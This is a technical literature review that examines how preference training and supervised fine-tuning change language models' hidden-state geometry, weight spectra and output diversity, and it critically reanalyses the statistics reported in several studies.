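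*GRAFT* reports three null controls and concludes that the effect is specific to alignment. The control that Saha and colleagues describe compares a model with itself, and the changes were below 0.0001. This rules out numerical noise, but any training that changes the weights could produce a larger value. The OLMo 2 pair is better evidence because it compares an SFT checkpoint with its DPO successor. Torsion changed by 0.006 on safe prompts and 0.004 on unsafe ones, from a starting level of about 0.98. These changes are detectable but well under 1%, and there is no comparison to show that preferences caused them.

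### One middle layer of one model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried to find the layer responsible for preference-trained behaviour by intervening in the model. The experiment used the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The method, activation patching, runs both models on the same text and replaces one layer's hidden states in the base model with those of the chat model. The outcome is the change in

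$$\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Patching the middle layers raised this gap the most, while early and late layers had little effect.

Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 kept a nonzero coefficient. This is weaker evidence for a single responsible layer than it appears, because LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. Distances at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, since each layer adds to the hidden states it receives and a difference at layer 8 therefore carries over to layer 9. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so pairs with a larger difference at layer 8 tended to show a smaller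 benefit from patching.

If the patch covers every token, patching the last layer makes the base model compute its predictions from the chat model's final hidden states, so its predictions should be almost the same as the chat model's. The weak effect of late layers could therefore mean that the chat model itself barely favours the preferred answers more than the base model does. The larger effect in the middle layers would then come from an artificial combination of the two models, and it might not show how training changed the base model.

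As controls, Chaudhury patched in random activations and the model's own activations, and also patched in the reverse direction. These help rule out errors in the procedure, but they do not show which stage of training produced the effect. The paper describes the chat model as supervised fine-tuned in the text but labels it DPO in a figure, and Meta's post-training included both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

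### Five families that barely changed

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found much less change in a comparison of 12 small models. Jeong gave the base and chat versions of six models short passages about 21 emotional states, including "afraid", "sad" and "neutral", then averaged the hidden states at the end of the passages for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean. For each model, Jeong calculated the distance between every pair of emotions at the layer where the emotions were furthest apart. The correlation in the table measures how similarly these distances are ranked in the base and chat versions.

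The table also gives each model's anisotropy, measured as the mean cosine similarity among 20 neutral sentences at the same layer. The last column shows the change in total variance, $1 - \bar c$, calculated from these values.

| Model | Correlation, base and chat | Anisotropy, base | Anisotropy, chat | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 | 0.532 | 0.491 | +9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 | 0.830 | 0.848 | −11% |
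| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 | 0.642 | 0.680 | −11% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 | 0.854 | 0.808 | +32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 | 0.649 | 0.627 | +6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 | 0.997 | 0.982 | about sixfold |

In five families, the arrangement of the emotions hardly changed. The chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.919, so post-training changed the arrangement in Llama 3.2 about as much as switching to a larger Llama would. Anisotropy rose in two models and fell in four, so post-training did not consistently narrow or widen the cone. The 32% for SmolLM2 may partly reflect a difference between layers, because its best layer moved from 13 to 11.

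Jeong suggests that post-training mainly reshapes representations that are still immature, as in Gemma 3 1B, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on one model. The low agreement between Gemma's base and chat versions is weak evidence of a large change, for two reasons. First, the base version produced invalid numbers from about layer 12 onwards at the numerical precision used, so layer 15, the best layer in the chat version, was never available for the base version, whose best layer was 9. Second, the emotion distances in base Gemma correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in every other model, which Jeong attributes to noise.

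The near-null result in the other families is evidence against only some kinds of change. Subtracting the mean removes any shift that all emotions share, and a rank correlation ignores changes that preserve the order of the distances. The best layers in the five stable families also lay between 38% and 54% of the way through the network, so the analysis could have missed a change in the last layers, where Das and colleagues looked for one in *SPINAL*.

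Two models with similar emotion geometry could also behave differently. The emotion distances of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81, which was typical for two different models in this study. But in ten test conversations each, Qwen gave up a correct answer under repeated pushback 80% of the time, and Llama did so 20% of the time.

### Separating preference training from SFT

Chaudhury and Jeong both compared base models with chat models, which cannot isolate the effect of preference training. If $G$ is any geometric statistic, then in a model whose post-training consists of SFT followed by preference training, the comparison yields the sum of two changes:

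$$G_{\text{chat}} - G_{\text{base}} = (G_{\text{SFT}} - G_{\text{base}}) + (G_{\text{chat}} - G_{\text{SFT}})$$

Suppose SFT raises effective rank by 20 and preference training then lowers it by 15. Comparing the base model with the final model shows a rise of 5, and a researcher who credits it to preference training gets the direction wrong. A null result is also ambiguous, because two large changes may have cancelled out. Measuring more pairs of base and final models doesn't help without the SFT checkpoints.

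We can't assume that SFT contributes little. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* followed four models with one to seven billion parameters through SFT alone. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by recording which clusters and loops appear and disappear as the distance at which points count as connected increases. Most of the reorganization happened very early in training. Training on helpful, harmless and mixed data produced distinguishable changes. The content of the data can therefore change representations in a distinctive way without a preference loss.

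*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject biases its hidden states so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. So even a change with a recognizable meaning is not specific to preference training. If the difference between two checkpoints seems to be about politeness or safety, the reason may only be that the training texts were polite or safe.

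Comparing the preference-trained checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint excludes changes made during SFT. *MENTIS* does this with an OLMo 2 pair, and Li and colleagues do it with the Tülu chain. But the preference stage also adds new prompts and more training steps, and either could change the statistic.

A parallel run of extra SFT on the preferred answers, started from the same checkpoint, would control for the prompts and the number of steps, but it would not separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of the DPO loss. To do that, researchers could run DPO from the same checkpoint with every label reversed, so that it favours the rejected answers, while keeping the texts, loss and learning rate the same. If effective rank moved in the same direction as before, the content of the preferences would be an unlikely cause. Random labels would be a less useful control, because the updates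 from different pairs would partly cancel and the model might move less.

Comparisons between methods have a similar problem. At the same learning rate, one method may move the model much further than another, and the larger movement may look like a signature specific to that method. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the starting model would reduce this but not remove it.

The experiment by Sinha and colleagues already has much of this structure, since all six methods start from the same checkpoint in each family. Adding an SFT branch, a branch with reversed labels, several seeds and one common set of test pairs could show whether any of the differences are specific to preferences. The models have only three to four billion parameters and LoRA trains a small fraction of their weights, so many research groups should be able to do these additional runs.

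## The low-rank shape of the change in activations and weights

Preference training can change a model's answers a great deal while barely changing effective rank, and it can also lower effective rank sharply without the model losing anything. Both effects appear in the simplest possible change, where training shifts every hidden state in the same direction.

### Adding one direction

Suppose training turns the hidden state $h(x)$ of a text $x$ into

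$$h'(x) = h(x) + a(x)\,v$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $a(x)$ is the distance that the hidden state moves. If $c$ is the covariance of $h$ and $a$, the new covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma + \mathrm{Var}(a)\,vv^\top + c\,v^\top + v\,c^\top$$

If $a$ is the same for every text, its variance and $c$ are both zero, so $\Sigma' = \Sigma$. Only the mean changes, so the centered effective rank and participation ratio stay the same.

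This shift can still change behaviour a lot. In the last layer, it adds $a\,v\cdot(w_s - w_t)$ to the log-odds of token $s$ over token $t$. Adding 5 multiplies the odds by 148, so a model that used to pick $s$ over $t$ 1% of the time would now pick it 60% of the time. No statistic based on the centered spectrum would detect this change.

If $a$ varies between texts but is uncorrelated with $h$, the variance along $v$ rises by $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ and the variance in every perpendicular direction stays the same. Take a cloud with 100 eigenvalues of 1, and let $a$ have a standard deviation of 5. One eigenvalue rises to 26, the total rises to 125, and

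$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{125^2}{26^2 + 99} \approx 20$$

Effective rank falls from 100 to about 63 and stable rank falls to 4.8, even though the variance in the other 99 directions is unchanged. Both statistics depend on shares of the total variance, and those 99 shares shrank only because the total grew. Anyone who finds a drop like this should check the eigenvalues before concluding that the model has lost directions.

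The statistics can also understate a change that affects few texts. Suppose training moves the hidden state by 5 for harmful requests only, and these make up 1% of the measurement corpus. The variance of $a$ is then $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 25 \approx 0.25$, and the participation ratio falls only from 100 to 99.9, even though the model may now refuse all of these requests. On a corpus without harmful requests, the statistics would not change at all.

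A shift along one direction can also raise effective rank. Real spectra are uneven, so adding variance along a low-variance direction flattens them. If $a$ is correlated with $h$, the shift can also cancel existing variance. For example, $a(x) = -v\cdot h(x)$ removes the component of $h$ along $v$.

### DPO as a steering vector

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO does little more than add a single steering vector, which is a vector added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Its theoretical argument starts from how DPO pushes a last-layer hidden state along the difference between two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. *MetaSteer* (2026) restates this result and notes that it holds for one next-token step and one fixed pair of tokens, and that the shift is a linear approximation. Other pairs of tokens have different rows, so the formula does not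 imply that all prompts share a direction.

The evidence for a shared direction is empirical. Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two dialogue datasets. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the base model's last-layer hidden state from the DPO model's, then averaged these shifts to get a vector $v^\star$. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$. When they stacked the shifts into a matrix, its second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

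At a cosine of 0.94, about 88% of a shift's squared length lies along $v^\star$. Raina and colleagues did not center the matrix of shifts, so this strong common component mostly reflects the average shift. If DPO shifted every prompt's hidden state by the same vector, the cosines would all be 1 and the centered effective rank of the hidden states would not change. They also report that spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, falls in the DPO model's upper layers. They describe no centering step there either, so a shift in the mean could explain the fall, and it doesn't contradict the rise in effective rank during DPO in the Tülu chain.

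They also added the vector to the base model's hidden states, which improved an automatic judge's scores and reduced toxicity up to a point, after which the text drifted from the prompt. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the DPO model's hidden states nearly restored the base model's behaviour, but this adds little to the cosine result. Because they froze the unembedding matrix, the old predictions must return once the last-layer hidden state is close to its old value, even if training reorganized every earlier layer. The experiment therefore can't support the paper's wider conclusion that DPO changes a model's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

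It also does not show that the direction is specific to preferences. Training started from a base model, so the shared shift might mostly represent the start of an assistant's reply. SFT on the preferred answers might well produce a similar vector, and Raina and colleagues report no such control.

Two other experiments suggest that one vector is too little for varied preferences. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes a vector made from 1,000 pairs in UltraFeedback by averaging the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Adding it lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but a gap remained to a trained adapter, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of a fixed vector. (This vector comes from differences between answers, so it may not match the shift that DPO itself would produce.)

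*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) reports training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO twice, once on preferences about helpfulness and once on preferences about verbosity. In most layers, the two weight updates had a cosine similarity near zero. This counts against a universal DPO direction in the weights. Even if each run adds a single vector, that vector probably depends on the preference data. The result doesn't show that these two preferences are unusually separate, because unrelated vectors in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway.

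### How low-rank the weight updates are

The simplest change to a weight matrix, a rank-one update $\Delta W = s\,u\,r^\top$ with unit vectors $u$ and $r$, can produce this kind of shift. It adds $s\,(r \cdot h)\,u$ to the layer's output, which moves the output along $u$ by $a(x) = s\,r\cdot h(x)$. If $r$ lines up with a large mean hidden state, $a$ is almost constant and the update acts like a steering vector. If $r$ lines up with a direction in which texts differ, the update changes the variance instead. Later layers transform the shift nonlinearly, so a rank-one update in one layer doesn't guarantee a rank-one shift at the final layer.

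In *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, Basu (2026) measured the stable rank of LoRA updates in four models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. After 800 steps of DPO on 2,000 examples from Anthropic-HH, the average stable rank was about 3.6, out of a maximum of 128 set by the LoRA rank. It showed no clear trend with model size.

Basu found a similar stable rank after plain next-token training on the preferred answers alone, so the low value is not specific to preference pairs. The leading directions of the two kinds of update overlapped three to five times as much as expected by chance. Stable rank had almost no correlation with how well the models separated preferred from rejected answers, but five checkpoints are too few to rule out a correlation. The loss was still falling when training stopped, and Basu saved no earlier adapters, so it is unclear whether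 the stable rank would stay near 3.6 with longer training.

Published checkpoints give larger numbers. *GRRR* covers 12 training chains from eight model families, and the table shows five of the chains. The size of an update is its norm divided by the norm of the weights before training. The spectral change is the largest change in any of a matrix's singular values, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

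| Starting model | Stage | Size of update | Spectral change | Stable rank of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 0.038 | 0.25% | 19.7 |
| | DPO | 0.007 | 0.03% | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT | 0.073 | 0.62% | 156.4 |
| | DPO | 0.002 | 0.02% | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT | 0.006 | 0.04% | 10.7 |
| | DPO | 0.0003 | 0.01% | 24.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 0.019 | 0.08% | 63.7 |
| | PPO | 0.001 | 0.01% | 19.6 |
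| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 0.290 | 8.63% | 277.5 |
| | RL on reasoning | 0.002 | 0.02% | 89.4 |

The DPO updates have stable ranks of 20 to 27, which is low for matrices with thousands of rows and columns but far from one. SFT produced both lower and higher values, so stable rank isn't a reliable sign of preference training. The DPO updates are small enough that they barely change the spectra of the full weight matrices, whose stable ranks are about 110 to 184 and changed by at most 0.05%.

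### Leading and residual directions

Even when an update's stable rank is near one, directions other than the leading one may contribute to its effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tried to measure what different parts of an update do. They first compared early and final LoRA updates in 12 settings, which combined three Qwen and Llama models, two training methods (DPO and GRPO), and two kinds of preferences (artificial and benchmark-derived). In every setting, a few leading singular values grew well above the others, but the others did not vanish.

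They followed one smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, more closely. The effective rank of its updates fell from 43.6 to 41.5 early in training and ended at 42.0, out of a possible 64. They conclude that the update does not become purely low-rank. But they calculate effective rank from singular values, which gives small directions a lot of weight. The three largest singular values at the end were about 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059. If the other 61 were all 0.001, their formula would give an effective rank of 41, but the stable rank would be 1.5. Their updates and Basu's may therefore have much the same shape.

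They next split the updates from two DPO runs into their 16 leading directions and the remaining 48 or fewer, and added each part to the base model separately. They did this only for these two runs, which used artificial tasks with checkable answers, and not for all 12 settings. One run favoured tasks with direct answers and the other favoured tasks that need several steps. The table shows accuracy on the standard wording of two test sets, one with tasks like those in training and one with "trap" tasks designed to expose shortcuts and overthinking.

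| Parts of the update loaded | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, trap tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 32.9% | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Both | 22.6% | 50.6% | 21.0% | 46.0% |
| Leading part | 0.7% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 45.4% |
| Residual part | 15.7% | 31.9% | 15.9% | 29.9% |

Zhang, Jin and colleagues infer that the leading part is mainly responsible for the effect on behaviour, because it changes the model a lot on its own, while the residual part alone hardly changes it. But on familiar tasks, the leading part alone made the model far worse than it was before training. Adding the residual part raised accuracy in the direct run from 0.7% to 22.6%, so the residual part has a large effect when the leading part is present.

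Swapping parts between runs supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared models by their mean absolute difference in accuracy over six tests. Adding the direct run's own residual to its leading part changed accuracy by 20 percentage points, while adding the other run's residual changed it by only 3. The residual therefore seems to work only with the leading part that developed alongside it, so a study that keeps only the top directions could miss one of two parts that work together.

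They also removed one part of the update after every training step. Keeping only the leading part recovered little of the gain on familiar tasks. When they kept only the residual, accuracy matched the base model's to four decimal places on every test set. This match may be an artifact of the method, because any direction that starts to grow soon ranks among the top 16, and the procedure then deletes it.

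A prominent leading direction also occurs in training without preferences, so it is not evidence of preference training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the leading direction of an update from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced most of the improvement in reasoning, though it did not account for most of the update's squared norm.

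### Rescaling old directions or mixing them

The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$, describes it as a set of channels. Each channel reads one input direction (a column of $V_0$), multiplies it by a singular value, and writes the result to one output direction (a column of $U_0$). Training can change the multipliers or connect inputs to different outputs. *GRRR* separates these possibilities by expressing the update in the old coordinates:

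$$P = U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ rescale existing channels, and the off-diagonal entries mix them. When the matrix isn't square, the update also has a third component that lies outside the existing channels.

Across all stages, the lists of singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. To find out whether the small rescaling part of each update matters, the researchers removed it and tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the average score by at least one point, the model without rescaling scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

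The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its score fell from 49.2 to 28.9. Without the rescaling part, the model often got stuck reconsidering its answer, and it wrote "Wait" 172 times on average, up from 46.

The count of 24 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it appears. In seven of the 25 cases, training had gained less than 4.3 points, so a model could have lost the entire gain and still passed. More importantly, the rescaling part was tiny in most cases, so removing it would have little effect whatever its role. The researchers checked this by removing a random part of the same size in the two chains with the most rescaling. In the Qwen3 8B chain, removing the rescaling lowered performance by 4.3 points and removing a random part lowered it by 15.2, so the rescaling mattered less than a random part. It mattered more in the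 DeepSeek-R1 chain, where the drops were 20.3 and 5.0 points. Elsewhere, neither removal had an effect larger than noise.

There is even less evidence on preference training. The 25 cases include two DPO stages and one PPO stage trained on preferences, in the Qwen2.5-Math, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 chains. All three models scored slightly higher without rescaling. But the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 stages trained general instruction following, and a mathematics test can't measure whether those models kept what they learned from preferences.

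### Whether spectra separate SFT from RL

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that SFT distorts the singular values of the weights while RLVR preserves them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose that each RL step changes the model's predictions only slightly, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the directions with the largest singular values.

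Both studies examined the same Qwen3 8B chain, and much of their disagreement about whether SFT distorts the spectrum comes from the choice of measure. Zhu and colleagues measure the change in singular values relative to their original size. The cosine similarity in *GRRR* ignores any change that multiplies all singular values by the same factor, and it depends mainly on the largest ones. By that measure, the spectrum is almost unchanged after the SFT stage, with a similarity of 0.99993, but the same study's stricter measure, in the table above, shows a spectral change of 8.63% for SFT and 0.02% for RL.

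The SFT update was also about 145 times larger than the RL update. A general inequality, which Zhu and colleagues use in their theory, limits how far any update can move the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_i' - \sigma_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}$$

If an update is 0.2% of the size of the matrix, the singular values can't move by more than 0.2% on this measure, whatever the reward or training method. Small updates are therefore enough to explain the stable spectrum under RL. The smallest SFT update in the table (Qwen2.5-Math) and the largest DPO update (Mistral) support this. Their sizes were 0.006 and 0.007, and their spectral changes were 0.04% and 0.03%. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) likewise found negligible changes in the singular values of attention matrices after both SFT and RL.

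Zhu and colleagues also found that RL left 36% to 92% of individual weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The size of the changes partly explains this difference too, because the weights are stored in bfloat16, which rounds very small changes away. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate. Size is not the whole explanation, though, because five RL runs from the same model changed the same weights more often than chance predicts. When the researchers rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's function, the overlap in that layer dropped to the chance level.

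A fairer comparison measures what share of an update changes singular values. *ISO* (2026) does this for an SFT model and an RLVR model that both started from Qwen2.5-14B. The RLVR update's share was about the same as a random update's, while the share for the SFT model, which was trained by distillation from another model, was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large. The shares in *GRRR* suggest that heavy distillation explains this difference better than SFT in general. In a square matrix of width 4,096, a random update would have about 0.02% of its squared norm on the diagonal of $P$. The two most heavily distilled SFT models had 20% and 15%, but five of the other nine had less than 0.05%.

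*GRRR* also reports a case where SFT and RL seem to have produced nearly the same update, with a cosine of 0.98 between their mixing parts. The cause is probably a wrong baseline. According to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base, but *GRRR* subtracts the weights of Qwen3-14B, which had already been post-trained. Both calculated updates therefore contain the same large difference between the two Qwen versions. The published update sizes are 0.0825 for RL and 0.084 for SFT. If the RL figure consists entirely of this shared difference, and SFT added a small perpendicular change, the expected cosine is $0.0825/0.084 \approx 0.98$. With the correct baseline, Zhu and colleagues found that RL had left 68% of the weights unchanged and SFT 19%.

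The two studies agree on preference training. Zhu and colleagues found almost the same singular values in Llama 3 8B Instruct before and after DPO or SimPO, as *GRRR* did for DPO and PPO. Since RLVR has the same effect, a stable weight spectrum can't identify preference training. The DPO results also raise doubts about the first step of Zhu and colleagues' theory, which concerns answers that the model generates during training, because standard DPO uses a fixed set of answers.

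### From weight spectra to hidden states

Hidden states can change even when the weight spectrum is stable. If the inputs to a layer have covariance $\Sigma$, its outputs have covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, which depends on how the channels of $W$ line up with the directions in which the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 along one axis and 9 along another, and $W$ multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1. Both outputs have variance 9, and the participation ratio is 2. If training swaps the two channels, the singular values are still 3 and 1, but the output variances become 1 and 81, and the participation ratio falls to 1.02. Mixing channels, which *GRRR* identifies as the main kind of change, can therefore collapse or expand the hidden states without changing the weight spectrum.

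A change in the weight spectrum can also leave the hidden states unchanged, for instance if it affects only channels whose input directions have no variance. Neither study measured hidden states, and *GRRR* also leaves out the normalization layers, which act on them directly. So its results are equally compatible with a rise in effective rank during DPO, which Li and colleagues report, and with a fall.

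## Mode collapse and the rank of representations

Mode collapse and a fall in effective rank both involve a loss of variety, but one can occur without the other. Mode collapse reduces the variety of answers a model gives to one prompt, while the effective rank in most of these studies describes how the model represents a fixed set of unrelated texts.

### How much variety each stage removes

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, all descended from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks, from summarization and coding to story writing. They used a separate encoder model to turn the answers into sentence embeddings, and measured variety as the average cosine distance between these embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think models reason at length before they answer, the Instruct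 models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Instruct row, SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, because that line's SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, where variety had already dropped. Karouzos and colleagues think variety rose because the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, while the Think checkpoint had been trained on the answers of only two teacher models. DPO doesn't always reduce variety either, since it slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks in the Think line.

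The same experiment includes a measure called the Vendi score, which has a direct link to geometry. Let $K$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between $n$ answers, and let $p_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This measure is the effective rank of the answers' embeddings, calculated from eigenvalues with every vector scaled to length 1 and no centering. It equals 1 if all 16 embeddings are the same and 16 if they are all perpendicular. The average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Mode collapse does lower this effective rank, but the embeddings come from a separate encoder, so the result doesn't measure any change in the post-trained model's own hidden states.

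In story writing, the final models told more similar stories in more varied language. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line. A judge model still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the variety in this task, but the judge preferred their stories in only about half of comparisons.

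Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports a much steeper drop between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. Liu asked each model 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers per question. Two answers belonged to the same cluster if their pairs of adjacent characters overlapped by at least 40%, or if a chain of answers with that much overlap connected them. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the instruct model averaged 3.58. The share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1% to 28.5%.

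Much of this drop depends on the limit on answer length. On a subset of 50 questions, the instruct model averaged 3.02 clusters with a limit of 40 tokens and 8.30 with a limit of 200. At the longer limit, 8% of questions still had a single cluster, compared with about 0% for the base model. Longer answers contain more incidental differences in wording, which count as variety when answers are grouped by character pairs. The size of the collapse also depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. When Liu grouped short answers by their embeddings instead, 79% of all 790 TruthfulQA questions had a single cluster, up from 40% with character pairs.

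The Qwen comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT, because the developers did not publish an SFT checkpoint. Liu therefore used two training chains with intermediate checkpoints. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, the average number of clusters fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR.

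Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but the evidence is weak. SFT and DPO removed about the same number of clusters in Zephyr, and the later stages restored some in Tülu 3. Liu bases this conclusion on the share of questions with a single cluster, which rose from 1.5% to 4% during Zephyr's DPO stage, an increase of five questions out of 200.

### A preference the base model already had

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers' embeddings. After SFT, the answers to most prompts already had a mean cosine similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised the average only a little. The study left base models out of this comparison because they need specially written prompts to give coherent answers. The answers were therefore already alike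 before preference training, but without the base models we can't tell how much SFT contributed.

To find out, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics or used the images that later proved popular. The fine-tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. In further runs, they added one metaphor for each test topic. If the added metaphor used the model's favoured image, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. If it used an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still favoured the river.

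The model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies of it, so Fortier and colleagues' inference that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it is too strong. Still, fine-tuning on 980 examples without any metaphors about time was enough to bring out the river metaphor. If fine-tuning mostly selects among options that the base model already favours, it could narrow the answers a lot without changing much about how the model represents text.

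### Differences between prompts and differences between answers

Let $h(x,y)$ be the hidden state at some position in answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $m(x)$ be its average over all the answers the model might sample for that prompt. The covariance of the hidden states over all prompts and answers then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x\big[m(x)\big]}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y\big(h(x,y)\mid x\big)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

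If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the within-prompt part is zero. Mode collapse, in its usual sense, concerns this part. Measurements on fixed texts reflect only differences between texts. For example, Li and colleagues' measurements use 15,000 web passages, each once, and none of the model's own answers.

Sampling answers and pooling them into one matrix doesn't solve the problem, because effective rank can rise when the answers become less varied. Suppose the between-prompt variance is 1 in each of 100 directions, and answers to the same prompt also vary, with variance 1 in ten of those directions. The pooled effective rank is about 97. If the model then collapses to a single answer per prompt, the within-prompt variance disappears, all 100 directions have equal variance, and the effective rank rises to 100.

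The token position of the hidden state also matters. At the end of the prompt, the within-prompt covariance is zero however varied a model's answers are, because the hidden state depends only on the prompt. The answers differ because sampling draws different tokens. The number of likely first tokens depends on where this hidden state lies relative to the rows of the unembedding matrix, and the spread of hidden states at this position doesn't measure that number.

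Models do lose some variety between prompts. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 15 tasks that call for a random choice, such as picking a digit. They introduced each task in 100 ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to a playful drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. The digits the base models chose most often depended on the wording. After SFT, nearly all wordings led to the same distribution, which closely matched one the base model had already produced for a particular wording. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage then moved more probability onto that distribution's most likely options.

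Samanta and colleagues did not need hidden states for this, but their prompts would be good inputs for measuring them. If 100 phrasings lead to the same prediction, their last-layer hidden states may well have moved closer together, at least in the directions that determine which digit the model predicts. Forward passes on a fixed set of paraphrases could be enough to detect this. Unrelated web texts would probably hide the change, because the distances between topics would be much larger than those between phrasings.

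Fine-tuning can make a model give the same answer even to prompts that ask for opposite answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, for example individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models increasingly chose that side by default and became worse at choosing the other side when explicitly told to. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, so it isn't specific to preference training.

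In most of these failures, the model also could not recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default. A model's default answer and its ability to tell the alternatives apart can therefore change separately. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary assistants.

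### Sharper predictions without a change of shape

A model can also lose variety without any change in the shape of its hidden states. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point in an answer, and one scores 1 higher than the other. The higher-scoring token has probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If we multiply the last-layer hidden state by 3, every score triples, so the gap grows to 3 and the probability rises to $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. The entropy of the choice, $-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, falls from 0.58 to 0.19 nats.

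These differences compound over an answer. If an answer contains ten such independent choices, two samples agree on all ten 0.7% of the time before the rescaling and 39% of the time after it.

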